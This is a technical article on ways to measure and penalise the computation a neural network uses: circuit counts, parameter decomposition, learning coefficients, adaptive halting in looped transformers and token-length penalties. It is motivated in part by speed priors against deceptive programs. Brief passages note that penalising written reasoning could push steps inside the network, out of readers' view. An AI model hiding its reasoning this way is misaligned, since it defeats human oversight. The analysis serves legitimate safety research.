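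Showing that no smaller set of components can do a task takes far more interventions than showing that one set can, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. He et al. measured both numbers in seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. In the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, they used 100 interventions to show that three attention heads are enough to recall a country's capital. Ruling out all 165,600 pairs of heads took 331,456 interventions, or about two per pair, which is the fewest their test can use to rule out a pair. Ruling out all sets of three in the same way would take at least 63 million.

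Before testing the seven models, the researchers recorded their claims that at most k heads suffice and predicted the cost of each. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. But they could establish the exact circuit size at 0.9 for only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For indirect-object identification in the largest model, they could only narrow the size to between 2 and 7.

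This difference in difficulty matters for comparing programs. The 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 needs exactly two heads to recall capitals, one fewer than the 3-billion-weight version. Showing that the smaller model needs fewer heads requires both the easier claim that two heads suffice for it and the harder claim that no two heads suffice for the larger model. An upper bound for each model is not enough, because the search may have done better on one model than on the other.

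Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse networks made of successive layers of neurons, like the feed-forward blocks of a transformer. One problem they study is finding a circuit, with no more than a given number of neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally help, and many of the problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

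Adolfi and colleagues distinguish a minimum circuit, the smallest in the network that does the task, from a minimal one, which stops working if it loses any part. Suppose a network can do a task using either heads A and B or heads C, D and E. The second set is minimal but not minimum, and an algorithm that starts by removing A can return the second set.

A more modest goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which has to contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. This is easy because removing neurons from the full network in any order must eventually break the behaviour, and a binary search can find a point where it fails in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons, so its size is a poor measure of computation.

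The hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. The search by He and colleagues could find exact sizes because it covered a few hundred heads and the circuits contained only two or three. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that the problem is generally this easy in practice, citing experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Developers can also train networks to have small circuits, as a later section describes.

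### What the count leaves out

In the example network, He and colleagues' test is easier to pass than the ablation test. Ablation removes the normal output of everything outside the circuit, whereas an interchange intervention keeps everything outside the set running and takes the replacement activations from a complete run on the donor input. Swapping the output of the working second-layer head was enough to change the prediction, so the circuit size by this test is 1, although that head could not have found the letter without the first-layer head.

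The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Its three heads are among the four that Kevin Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads when they first described the circuit for this task. Other heads first detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from it, and those later heads copy the remaining name into the prediction. Because He and colleagues intervened only at the last token, their count leaves out work at earlier positions. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The three heads contain about 590,000 of the model's 124 million weights, less than 0.5%, but the task uses a larger share of the network's computation than that.

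The count measures how many components carry one piece of information at one point. In the recurrent networks, that information was the parity of the first three bits. A network that spreads it over three hidden units doesn't necessarily do more work than one that keeps it in two, since both update all six units at every step. To estimate the total work, a researcher would first have to know which variables the program uses, then repeat the test for each one at every position where the program uses it.

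A researcher could propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. Because a variable may be spread across many neurons in a complicated way, researchers often use an alignment map, a function that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. They set a variable to a new value, translate the result back into activations and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this test is vacuous if there is no limit on the map. With non-linear maps, the test could succeed more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights.

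For example, a layer might store six input bits without processing them. A sufficiently powerful map can calculate their parity, and can change it by replacing the stored bits with a string of the opposite parity. The layer then appears to contain a parity variable, although the map has done all the calculation.

He and colleagues avoid this problem in their circuit counts by replacing whole heads and hidden units, without any map. Another solution is to allow only linear maps, which cannot calculate parity from separate bits, but these will miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect results as training progressed, so the complexity of the map is informative. A measure of effective computation that uses flexible maps would have to include the map's computation. Otherwise, a more powerful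 map could make the network's circuit look smaller without any change in the network.

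## Counting the parameters used on each input

Parameter decomposition is the interpretability method closest to a per-input measure of computation. It splits a network's weights into parameter components, which add up to the original weights and should each carry out one mechanism. Researchers can then count how many components the network needs for a particular input. Circuit size is a coarser measure because it counts whole heads or neurons and gives one number for an entire task.

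Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They set three requirements:

- The components must sum to the network's weights.
- The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component should be simple, which means that it involves few weight matrices and has low rank in each.

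A matrix of rank one computes one weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies a fixed vector by the result. A matrix of rank r is equivalent to the sum of r such operations. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, but if its rank is one, 128 numbers are enough to specify it.

Each requirement rules out a trivial way to satisfy the others. Without the third, for example, the whole network could count as one component, and every input would need exactly one component.

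### The description-length cost

Braun and colleagues base the requirements on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here, a sender must describe to a receiver the parameters that the network uses on an input. If both already have a numbered list of C components, the sender needs log₂ C bits to name each active one. If the receiver has no list, the sender must transmit the component itself. A matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns takes about r(m + n) numbers, so this part of the description grows in proportion to the rank.

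Adding the two parts gives the cost of describing the parameters used on an input x,

cost(x) = Σ s_c(x) × (log₂ C + α × r_c),

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active and 0 if not, r_c is its rank summed over all the matrices it involves, and α sets how many bits each unit of rank counts for. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write out this cost, summed over a batch of data, to decide how to group small pieces into larger components. APD works on the same two quantities less directly, by limiting how many components are active and penalising their total rank.

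The two-layer example network has 12 weight matrices, each of rank at most 64, so its total rank is at most 768. Suppose two programs in this network each decompose into 1,024 components, so that naming one component takes 10 bits. On the string K R T K, program A uses three components with ranks 1, 1 and 4, while program B uses five components of rank 1. The last row of the table treats the whole network as a single component, so naming it takes no bits.

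| | Active components | Bits to name them | Total rank | Cost if α = 5 | Cost if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 210 |
| Program B | 5 | 50 | 5 | 75 | 200 |
| Undivided network | 1 | 0 | 768 | 3,840 | 23,040 |

Program A has the lower cost when α is below 20, and program B does when α is above 20. Nothing in the networks determines α, so a researcher who compares two programs this way has to choose it, and a different choice might change the result.

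The same setting determines how finely to divide the weights. Suppose two rank-one components are active equally often, and a share q of the inputs that use one also use the other. Merging them saves a name whenever both are active but adds unnecessary rank whenever only one is. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that merging lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ C) / 2,

provided that C is large. With 1,024 components and α = 20, the two must occur together more than 80% of the time. With α = 5, just over 50% is enough.

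### From fixed counts to learned ones

APD trains its components from an already trained network, which it leaves unchanged. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network again with only their sum as its weights, and adjusts those components to bring the output closer to the original. Because rank changes in whole steps and gives no useful gradient, APD penalises a smooth substitute based on the matrices' singular values.

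Braun and colleagues tested this on networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one, 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. APD had 130 components available and found one for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. The researchers then ablated half the components at random. The output changed little if they spared the component responsible for the active input and a great deal if they didn't. However, some components also carried part of a second function.

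APD is impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network, so 130 components take up as much memory as 130 copies of it. It also has a more basic flaw as a measure of computation, because the researcher has to choose k, the number of components used per input, in advance. In the experiments k was an average over a batch, so some inputs could use more components than others, but the researcher still fixed the total.

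*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, and researchers can group them into full components afterwards. SPD replaces k with small networks trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (the original network works equally well without it) to 1 (the original network needs all of it).

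SPD tests these predictions by random ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, one with an importance of 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 may keep any amount. Training then pushes the ablated network's output towards the original output while a penalty pushes every importance towards 0. The number of active subcomponents is now a result of training, although it still depends on the strength of the penalty.

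### Ablation by an adversary

Random ablation tests only a small sample of the possible combinations, so it can miss the harmful ones. The AI company Goodfire published a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. VPD keeps the random masks but adds others that an optimiser chooses to make the output as wrong as possible. The optimiser may weaken each subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allows. If it can still ruin the output, the predictions were too low, and training has to raise them or find better subcomponents.

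The difference is clearest when two components cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes everything unimportant at once would count neither. VPD counts both because removing only one changes the output. This suits a measure of computation, because the network still does both calculations even though their effects cancel.

VPD also closes a loophole in the description-length cost, which leaves out the list of components because the sender transmits it only once. The list could contain a separate low-rank component for each of a million inputs, each giving the right output on its own input alone. Each input would need only one component, which would take 20 bits to name. Another component that is never active could make the components sum to the original weights. The list would then be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works.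 It would fail VPD's test, because partly switching on the components for other inputs would change the output.

An adversary can also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 circuits that an input does not need each add an error to the output, +0.01 for half of them and -0.01 for the other half. When all of them run, the errors cancel, but an adversary that removes every circuit with a negative error leaves a total error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call these circuits unimportant, so in their evaluation they make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, which stops it from exploiting the accidental errors of a single text.

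### The count for a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the input and output maps. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had a non-negligible average importance. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token, with 45, 19, 50 and 92 in the four layers.

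The count gives a rough estimate of the arithmetic involved. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of a feed-forward matrix contains 3,840. The 205 subcomponents contain between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1% to 3% of the weights in the decomposed matrices. If hardware could run only those subcomponents, it would do about 1% to 3% of the multiplications that the full matrices require.

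The 205 subcomponents do not reproduce the model exactly. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 (lower is better). With every subcomponent switched on, the loss is 2.72, so the decomposition itself loses very little. The loss is 2.84 under random ablation and 2.94 with only the subcomponents of non-zero importance. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training computation, so the discarded subcomponents account for much of what it learned later. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 raises the loss to 3.02.

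The gap is larger when an adversary chooses the ablations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Given enough steps, an adversary can thus ruin the model's predictions by weakening only parts that VPD labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition could be considerably more robust, but they don't know how much robustness to require.

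### Six subcomponents or 150

The test changes the count even more for a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible by keeping the decomposition fixed and finding new importances for this prediction alone.

When the researchers removed everything outside the chosen set, six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". Four carried the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detected the verb and raised the probability of a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, well above the full model's. The researchers then let an adversary choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on and how strongly. After four optimisation steps, the probability was below 0.0005. A search that used random ablation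 kept 14 subcomponents, and that set failed the same test.

A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under adversarial ablation was 0.443. On "The prince lost", a similar search kept 160 subcomponents and reached 0.383 for "his". The two sets shared 95 subcomponents at the same positions, which suggests that many of the extra subcomponents are not specific to sentences about princesses.

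Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that would predict other words. Those pathways need no suppression when everything else is turned off, but in the complete model they are active and part of the computation goes into suppressing them. Six is therefore a reasonable estimate of the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction, while 150 is closer to the number the model relies on when it runs normally.

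They believe that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, because it also removed everything outside a subnetwork instead of letting an adversary choose which combination of parts to remove. That is plausible, but the experiments tested only subnetworks of VPD's own subcomponents, so the ratio of 150 to 6 can't be used to correct counts of attention heads.

### Description length and running time

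A count of active subcomponents includes parallel work and can differ between two programs in the same architecture. Its maximum and average over inputs are both easy to calculate. However, it measures the description length of the parts the network uses, not the time they take to run.

Five rank-one subcomponents add the same amount to the count whether they work side by side in one layer or one after another in five. The count is therefore the same for the chain of gates for parity as for the tree. Repetition causes a similar problem. When the recurrent Sokoban network takes ten extra steps before a move, it runs the same weights ten more times. This adds arithmetic, but a description that lists the weights used for the move need not get longer.

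The count also omits interactions between subcomponents. In the second layer of the language model, the matrices that produce attention scores have 15 and 48 subcomponents in use. Each of the 15 can interact with each of the 48, giving 720 possible pairs, but the count rises only with the number of active subcomponents. Feed-forward neurons combine subcomponents in more complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the description length of the parameters is only a proxy for that of the forward pass, and that no general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists yet.

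Memorisation is a harder case because the adversary exposes lookup tables that exist only in the decomposition, not those that the network really contains. Suppose a network stored the answers to all 12,769 additions modulo 113 as separate components. It would use only one component per sum, and identifying that component would take fewer than 14 bits. A network that calculated the answer with several circles would probably use more components on every input. A per-input count would then favour the table, the kind of program that Colognese warned would fail on new inputs.

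### Many computations in the same weights

A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. It can also perform computation in superposition, carrying out more computations than it has neurons by spreading each one over several neurons and reusing those neurons for other computations. In theory, this works when each input needs only a few of the computations, because interference from the others then stays small.

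Counting neurons is misleading when functions share them. A function spread over ten neurons looks like ten units of work, even though the same neurons are also used by dozens of other functions. Parameter decomposition was designed for this situation, and it separated the functions in the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. That network may not be a true example of what the theory describes, however. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on having few active inputs than the theory requires, so they used the more cautious name "compressed computation".

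A rank-one subcomponent can still combine several computations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, with just one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight, and the sum of each group is also a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore have either eight subcomponents or 64. Either way, only one is active on any input, so the penalty on importance does not favour the finer division.

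Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Partly for this reason, they added a penalty that rises slightly faster than s, the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. The penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s), which is about 4,480 for one subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens, but totals about 3,990 for two that are important on 250 tokens each. This encourages VPD to separate computations that occur on different inputs.

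The hardware runs the unneeded circuits on every input, and their interference changes the output very slightly. A count based on effects therefore needs a threshold to exclude them. Bushnaq and colleagues defend leaving them out because this makes the description much shorter and rarely makes it wrong. Excluding them is also reasonable when measuring effective computation, if the threshold is the same for every network in a comparison.

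### How stable the count is

The size of a decomposition could simply reflect how many parts the researcher made available. This happens with transcoders, which approximate a network's feed-forward blocks with a dictionary of simpler units. In the same language model, the number of units they used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD, however, used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether the researchers gave it half, twice or four times the usual number. (These totals differ from 9,972 because this experiment used a different criterion for counting a subcomponent as in use.) The number active per input and the quality of the reconstruction also stayed about the same.

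The count is less robust to other choices. The strength of the penalty on importance is one of VPD's most sensitive settings. Too high a penalty makes the reconstruction poor, and too low a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active at once. The random seed also matters. In decompositions of the same model from different seeds, the best matches between rank-one subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. There may be many equally good ways to divide a network. As with circuits, that does not invalidate a count if the divisions have the same size, but someone would need to check this for each network.

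A fair comparison of two programs would use the same settings and several seeds for both, and compare their counts at equal reconstruction loss. A count of 205 at a loss of 2.94 and a count of 150 at a loss of 3.02 may describe the same program at two levels of detail.

Such a comparison takes a lot of computation. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model, and it was trained on a quarter as many tokens. By the usual rule of counting operations per weight and token, training this network alone took about twice as much arithmetic as the original training run, not counting the arithmetic needed to run the ablated models. VPD in this form can be used to examine a finished network, but it takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

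### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure that needs no decomposition. Its local learning coefficient estimates how many of a network's parameters are effective, in the sense that changing them would harm performance. Consider all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

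ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

For two weights a and b, suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by a² + b². The region where this excess is at most ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the excess is a², b has no effect, the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. Each weight with a quadratic effect on the loss therefore adds 1/2 to λ. If the excess is a⁴, the loss hardly changes near the minimum and λ = 1/4, so the weight counts as half an effective parameter.

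In a large network, researchers can't calculate the volume directly. They let the weights wander at random near the trained setting while the loss pulls them back, and measure how far the loss rises on average. For n training examples the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained setting).

George Wang and colleagues refined the measure in 2024 so that it could apply to a single attention head or a particular kind of data.

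The coefficient λ is also related to description length. In Watanabe's theory, the part of the description that encodes the model grows as λ × ln n. This part covers the whole program, including the list of components that the per-input measure leaves out. The network that stores 12,769 answers would need only one entry for each sum, but changing any entry would raise the loss on some input, so every entry contributes to λ. A network that calculates the answers compactly would probably have a much lower λ.

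The coefficient λ is a poor measure of how much of the program runs on a particular input. A large store of facts that the network uses one at a time could have a high λ and a low per-input count, while a short procedure that uses all its parts on every token could have the reverse. Neither measure depends on the order in which the parts run. A developer who wants to discourage long calculations without rewarding memorisation would have to combine a per-input count with a penalty on the whole program, and measure depth separately.

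## Putting a cost on computation into the training loss

A penalty on the raw operation count is a constant, so it has no effect on training. With a measure that varies with the weights, the objective becomes

loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ × C(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and C(θ) for the measured cost. The cost can be an average or a maximum over the training inputs. The setting λ is an exchange rate. It fixes how much task loss the developer will accept in return for saving one unit of computation.

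### What the penalty requires of a measure

Training changes the weights slightly at each of a very large number of steps, and the penalty has to supply a direction of change every time, so the measure must take little compute. The measure can be inexact, because training already works with noisy estimates from small batches of examples. A developer could measure the computation used on one token in a hundred, as long as the errors average out.

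Measuring effective depth by applying the logit lens after each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers takes almost four times as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass, because each application uses the output map, which has about 39 million of the model's 124 million weights. Sampling a few tokens would make this practical.

Circuit size is harder to include in the training loss. If a batch contains 1,000 texts and a backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, one training step takes the arithmetic of about 3,000 forward passes. With texts of equal length, the 331,456 interventions that He and colleagues needed to rule out pairs of heads for recalling capitals would take the arithmetic of at least 110 training steps, and they yield one number about one task. Automated discovery is also slow. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran ACDC only on the two smallest models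 in his study, where each run took between 3.4 and 5.9 hours. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the heavy computation of such methods to testing edges one by one. Learning an on/off mask for all the edges together avoids this, but it requires a parameter for every candidate edge and repeated backward passes. Parameter decomposition takes even more computation, since VPD used more arithmetic than the language model's original training run.

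The measure also needs a gradient that gradient descent can use. The number of heads in a circuit is a whole number, and a tiny change in the weights almost never alters it, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. One remedy is to give each component a probability of being switched on and penalise the expected number of active components, which changes smoothly with those probabilities. Another is reinforcement learning, which tries random variations and makes the ones that score better more likely.

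Finally, the measure has to stay valid while the network changes. In ten recurrent networks studied by He and colleagues, circuit size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. Senthil Kumar cites studies in which finetuning moved a task to different heads, making earlier maps of the circuit out of date. A developer who penalises circuit size therefore has to keep finding and measuring the circuit throughout training, and check that a lower measurement means less computation.

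### An example with three programs

Suppose training could produce any of three programs in the same architecture. Program A is accurate but uses a lot of computation, program B is slightly less accurate but uses less, and program C has memorised the training examples. All the numbers are invented.

| Program | Training loss | Cost | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.002 | Loss on held-out data |
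|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 40 | 0.340 | 0.380 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.32 | 25 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.33 |
| Memoriser | 0.31 | 10 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 1.90 |

If only A and B existed, the penalty would work as intended. B has the lower total when

0.32 + 25λ < 0.30 + 40λ,

which means that λ must exceed 0.02/15, or about 0.0013. But the memoriser has both a lower training loss and a lower cost than B, so it beats B at every value of λ. It beats A once λ exceeds 0.01/30, or about 0.0003. As the developer raises λ from zero, the best program changes from A to the memoriser, and B never wins.

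The penalty causes this failure, because training would have favoured A without it. The developer would see a small rise in training loss and a large fall in computation, as she hoped. Only data held out of training would show that the network is the memoriser.

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese proposes addressing this problem by testing for generalisation during training while keeping the speed prior. A commenter replied that most programs that pass such a test would still be lookup tables, with just enough extra entries to pass. More varied tests would force the table to grow, but only a penalty on the whole program, rather than on each input, would increase as a result.

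Another commenter suspected that the trade-off is unavoidable. On one account, networks generalise because training roughly amounts to sampling from a simplicity prior, so any other bias would make them generalise worse. A third commenter objected that a speed prior also works in theory, and that the question is what would differ in practice. In the example, a penalty with λ below 0.0003 neither helps nor harms, because A wins just as it would without one.

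A weighted sum also can't select some programs that a fixed limit on cost can. If we set the memoriser aside and add a program D with a loss of 0.315 and a cost of 35, D beats A only if λ is above 0.003 and beats B only if λ is below 0.0005, so no value of λ selects it. A developer who instead asks for the lowest loss among programs with a cost of at most 35 gets D.

### Colognese's training schemes

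Colognese's idealised scheme, computational annealing, uses such a limit. The search begins with programs that use at most some small amount c of computation on average. If none of them performs well enough, c rises slightly and the search starts again among the larger set. The first program to succeed should use close to the least computation that the task requires. To save time, c can rise quickly until a program succeeds, fall until none does, and then rise again more slowly. In the three-program example, if a training loss of 0.32 counts as good enough, annealing stops when c reaches 10 and returns the memoriser.

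Annealing is only a thought experiment, because nobody can restrict training to programs that use less than a given average amount of computation. A crude practical version is to train a small network and replace it with a slightly larger one whenever it fails. Colognese calls this doomed because it requires too much retraining. A commenter added that limiting a network's size restricts its description length more than its running time.

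In a scheme called pondering, a network runs several times on the same task and receives its earlier output as part of its input, so it can use that output as a scratchpad. Training starts with a small number of runs per task and gradually increases it until performance is good. Every task gets the same number of runs, so this gives a maximum speed prior. For an average-case speed prior, a separate model could predict how many runs each task needs, or the loss could penalise the average number of runs.

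Pondering adds computation in large jumps. If an honest program needs the equivalent of 1.1 runs, it gets two, which leaves 0.9 of a run to spare. Colognese worries that after such a jump the search might find a misbehaving program before it finds an honest one. Early exit allows smaller jumps. It attaches outputs to some or all layers and changes the loss to encourage answers from early layers. The developer has to penalise later outputs heavily enough to have an effect, but not so heavily that the network can't use computation it needs. Colognese suggests starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until performance is satisfactory.

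### Learning when to stop

Researchers had been training networks to choose their own number of steps since 2016, when Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time. After each step t, the network outputs a halting value h_t between 0 and 1. It stops at step N, the first at which the sum of these values comes within a small margin of 1. The remainder is

R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1)),

and the objective is

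task loss + τ × (N + R),

where τ plays the part of λ. If the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps with a remainder of 0.2, so the cost is 3.2. N is a whole number and gives no gradient, but R does. Training can raise the first two values until they add up to almost 1, at which point the network stops a step earlier.

The network's output is an average over its steps, weighted by the halting values, with R as the weight of the last step. PonderNet, which Andrea Banino and colleagues introduced in 2021, asks for a complete prediction at every step instead. A small added module called a gate gives the probability e_t that the network stops at step t if it has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step t is then

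q_t = e_t × (1 − e_1) × … × (1 − e_(t−1)),

and the last permitted step T receives whatever probability is left. With a limit of three steps, e_1 = 0.2 and e_2 = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which makes 2.2 steps on average. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, write the objective for gates of this kind as

Σ q_t × ℓ_t + β × KL(q‖π),

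where ℓ_t is the task loss of the prediction at step t. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stopping probabilities and a target distribution π that the developer chooses.

This term does not always rise with the number of steps. One of Popescu and colleagues' targets gives the first step a probability of 0.3 and each later step 70% of the previous one's, except that the sixth and last step gets the remainder. The six probabilities are about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. The penalty is therefore 1.92β for a program that always stops after three steps, but only 1.78β for one that always runs all six. Penalising the expected number of steps, Σ t × q_t, would be a simpler way to discourage computation.

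### Looped transformers

Several recent language models are looped transformers, which pass the text through the same block of layers more than once. The best-known family with a trained gate is Ouro, which runs its block up to four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that a gate trained on the task loss alone ends up always stopping at the last loop. Ouro's objective therefore includes a term that rewards spreading the stopping probability over the loops. This term is equivalent to the divergence above with the same target probability for every loop.

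Ouro's developers chose equal targets so that the objective would not favour more or less computation overall. With four loops, the penalty is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β, whether the model always stops after the first loop or always uses all four. The objective therefore contains no speed prior, although Ouro can save computation on easy tokens.

In practice, Ouro's stopping points depend less on difficulty than its designers intended. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) examined four released models and found that nearly all tokens stopped after two or three loops, usually the same number as the previous token, and almost none stopped after one. They attribute this to Ouro applying the target to each token separately. Suppose there are two loops, and half the tokens are easy and always stop after the first, while the other half are hard and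 always run both. Each token then receives the maximum penalty, even though the tokens as a group match the target. Mishra and colleagues instead applied the target to the average over the whole batch, so this arrangement receives no penalty. In small models they trained from scratch, stopping points became much more varied. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces.

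Another problem was that stopping a token early saved no computation. In each loop, a token's attention heads use records of earlier tokens from the same loop, so a token that has stopped after two loops must still go through the third in case a later token needs its record. Mishra and colleagues instead let later tokens use a stopped token's last available record. The Ouro model with 1.4 billion weights then averaged 62.9% on four benchmarks while using 3.05 loops per generated token, compared with 64.2% for four loops and 60.5% for three. At an average of 2.39 loops it scored 59.5%, compared with 35.8% for exactly two. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) likewise found that, on grade-school maths problems, variable stopping gave higher accuracy than a fixed number of loops equal to the average, both for Ouro and for another looped model,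 Huginn.

Pressure to stop early can ruin training if it comes too soon. When Mishra and colleagues held β at 0.1 from the start, their small models did all their processing in the first loop and passed the result almost unchanged through the rest. They had to start with a weak term and strengthen it after the model had learned some language. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which the gate settles on the first loop early in training. The later loops then receive no gradient, and the model continues training as an ordinary transformer. The language-modelling loss does not show the collapse while it happens, so developers have to monitor the stopping probabilities.

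These collapses count against Colognese's suggestion of starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it until performance is satisfactory. A later loop that receives no gradient has no obvious way to recover when the penalty falls, though it might, and neither study tested this.

Popescu and colleagues found that learning to stop can make a network's intermediate predictions worse. They trained looped transformers on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per problem and up to six loops. Some networks had a gate that learned when to stop. The rest had no gate and were trained to minimise Σ π_t × ℓ_t, where ℓ_t is the loss after loop t and the fixed weights π_t were largest for the early loops. After training, the networks without a gate stopped as soon as their leading answer was far enough ahead of the next. They reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 99% with 1.6.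 Networks with a simple gate and the same target needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, and none of them reached 98%.

The gates did assign more loops to hard problems. To find out what was going wrong, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on networks that had been trained without a gate, but brought no improvement on those trained with one. The stopping probabilities q_t also determine how much each loop's error counts in training, so a gate that favours certain loops leaves the rest poorly trained. Developers who want fast programs therefore have a reason to reward good early answers during training and choose the stopping rule afterwards.

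Running fewer loops saves time, but in very small models the speedup is smaller than the reduction in loops. In the arithmetic networks, cutting the average from 6 loops to 1.26 made them only 1.36 times as fast, because other operations took up much of the running time. The trained gate made Ouro-1.4B between 1.24 and 1.58 times as fast on the four benchmarks timed, but lowered accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points.

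### Charging for written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing is a close relative of Colognese's pondering network, since each token it writes becomes part of its later input. He makes the comparison himself, and measures the computation available for a task by the network's size multiplied by the total length of its runs. The corresponding penalty in reinforcement learning is

reward = score for the answer − λ × number of tokens.

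Suppose a model can answer 90% of problems correctly with 2,000 tokens each, or 80% with 500 tokens each. If a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts λ, the short method has the higher average reward when λ is above about 0.00007 (0.1/1,500). On easy problems, where both methods are equally accurate, the short method has the higher reward for any positive λ.

This penalty meets two of the requirements easily, because counting tokens takes negligible computation and reinforcement learning needs no gradient of the count. But it doesn't penalise computation within a forward pass, so a model can reduce its token count equally well by dropping unnecessary steps or by doing some steps inside the network, where a reader can't follow them.

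### Switching off weights and activations

Penalties on steps apply to whole passes through a block. To charge for smaller parts, a developer can attach a mask to each weight, neuron or connection, which multiplies it by 1 or 0. The number of masks left on is called the L0 norm. If mask i is on with probability p_i, the objective becomes

expected task loss + λ × Σ p_i.

If three masks have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being on, the expected number on is 1.5. Training can lower this number smoothly, and a part stays on if removing it would raise the task loss by more than λ, the penalty for each part that is on. In 2018, Christos Louizos and colleagues developed a practical version with random masks that can be exactly zero but still provide a gradient.

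In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on a toy language-modelling task. Under strong penalties the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so the researchers stopped rewarding it for going below a set number of active weights. Even then, the method gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than a simpler method that uses no λ.

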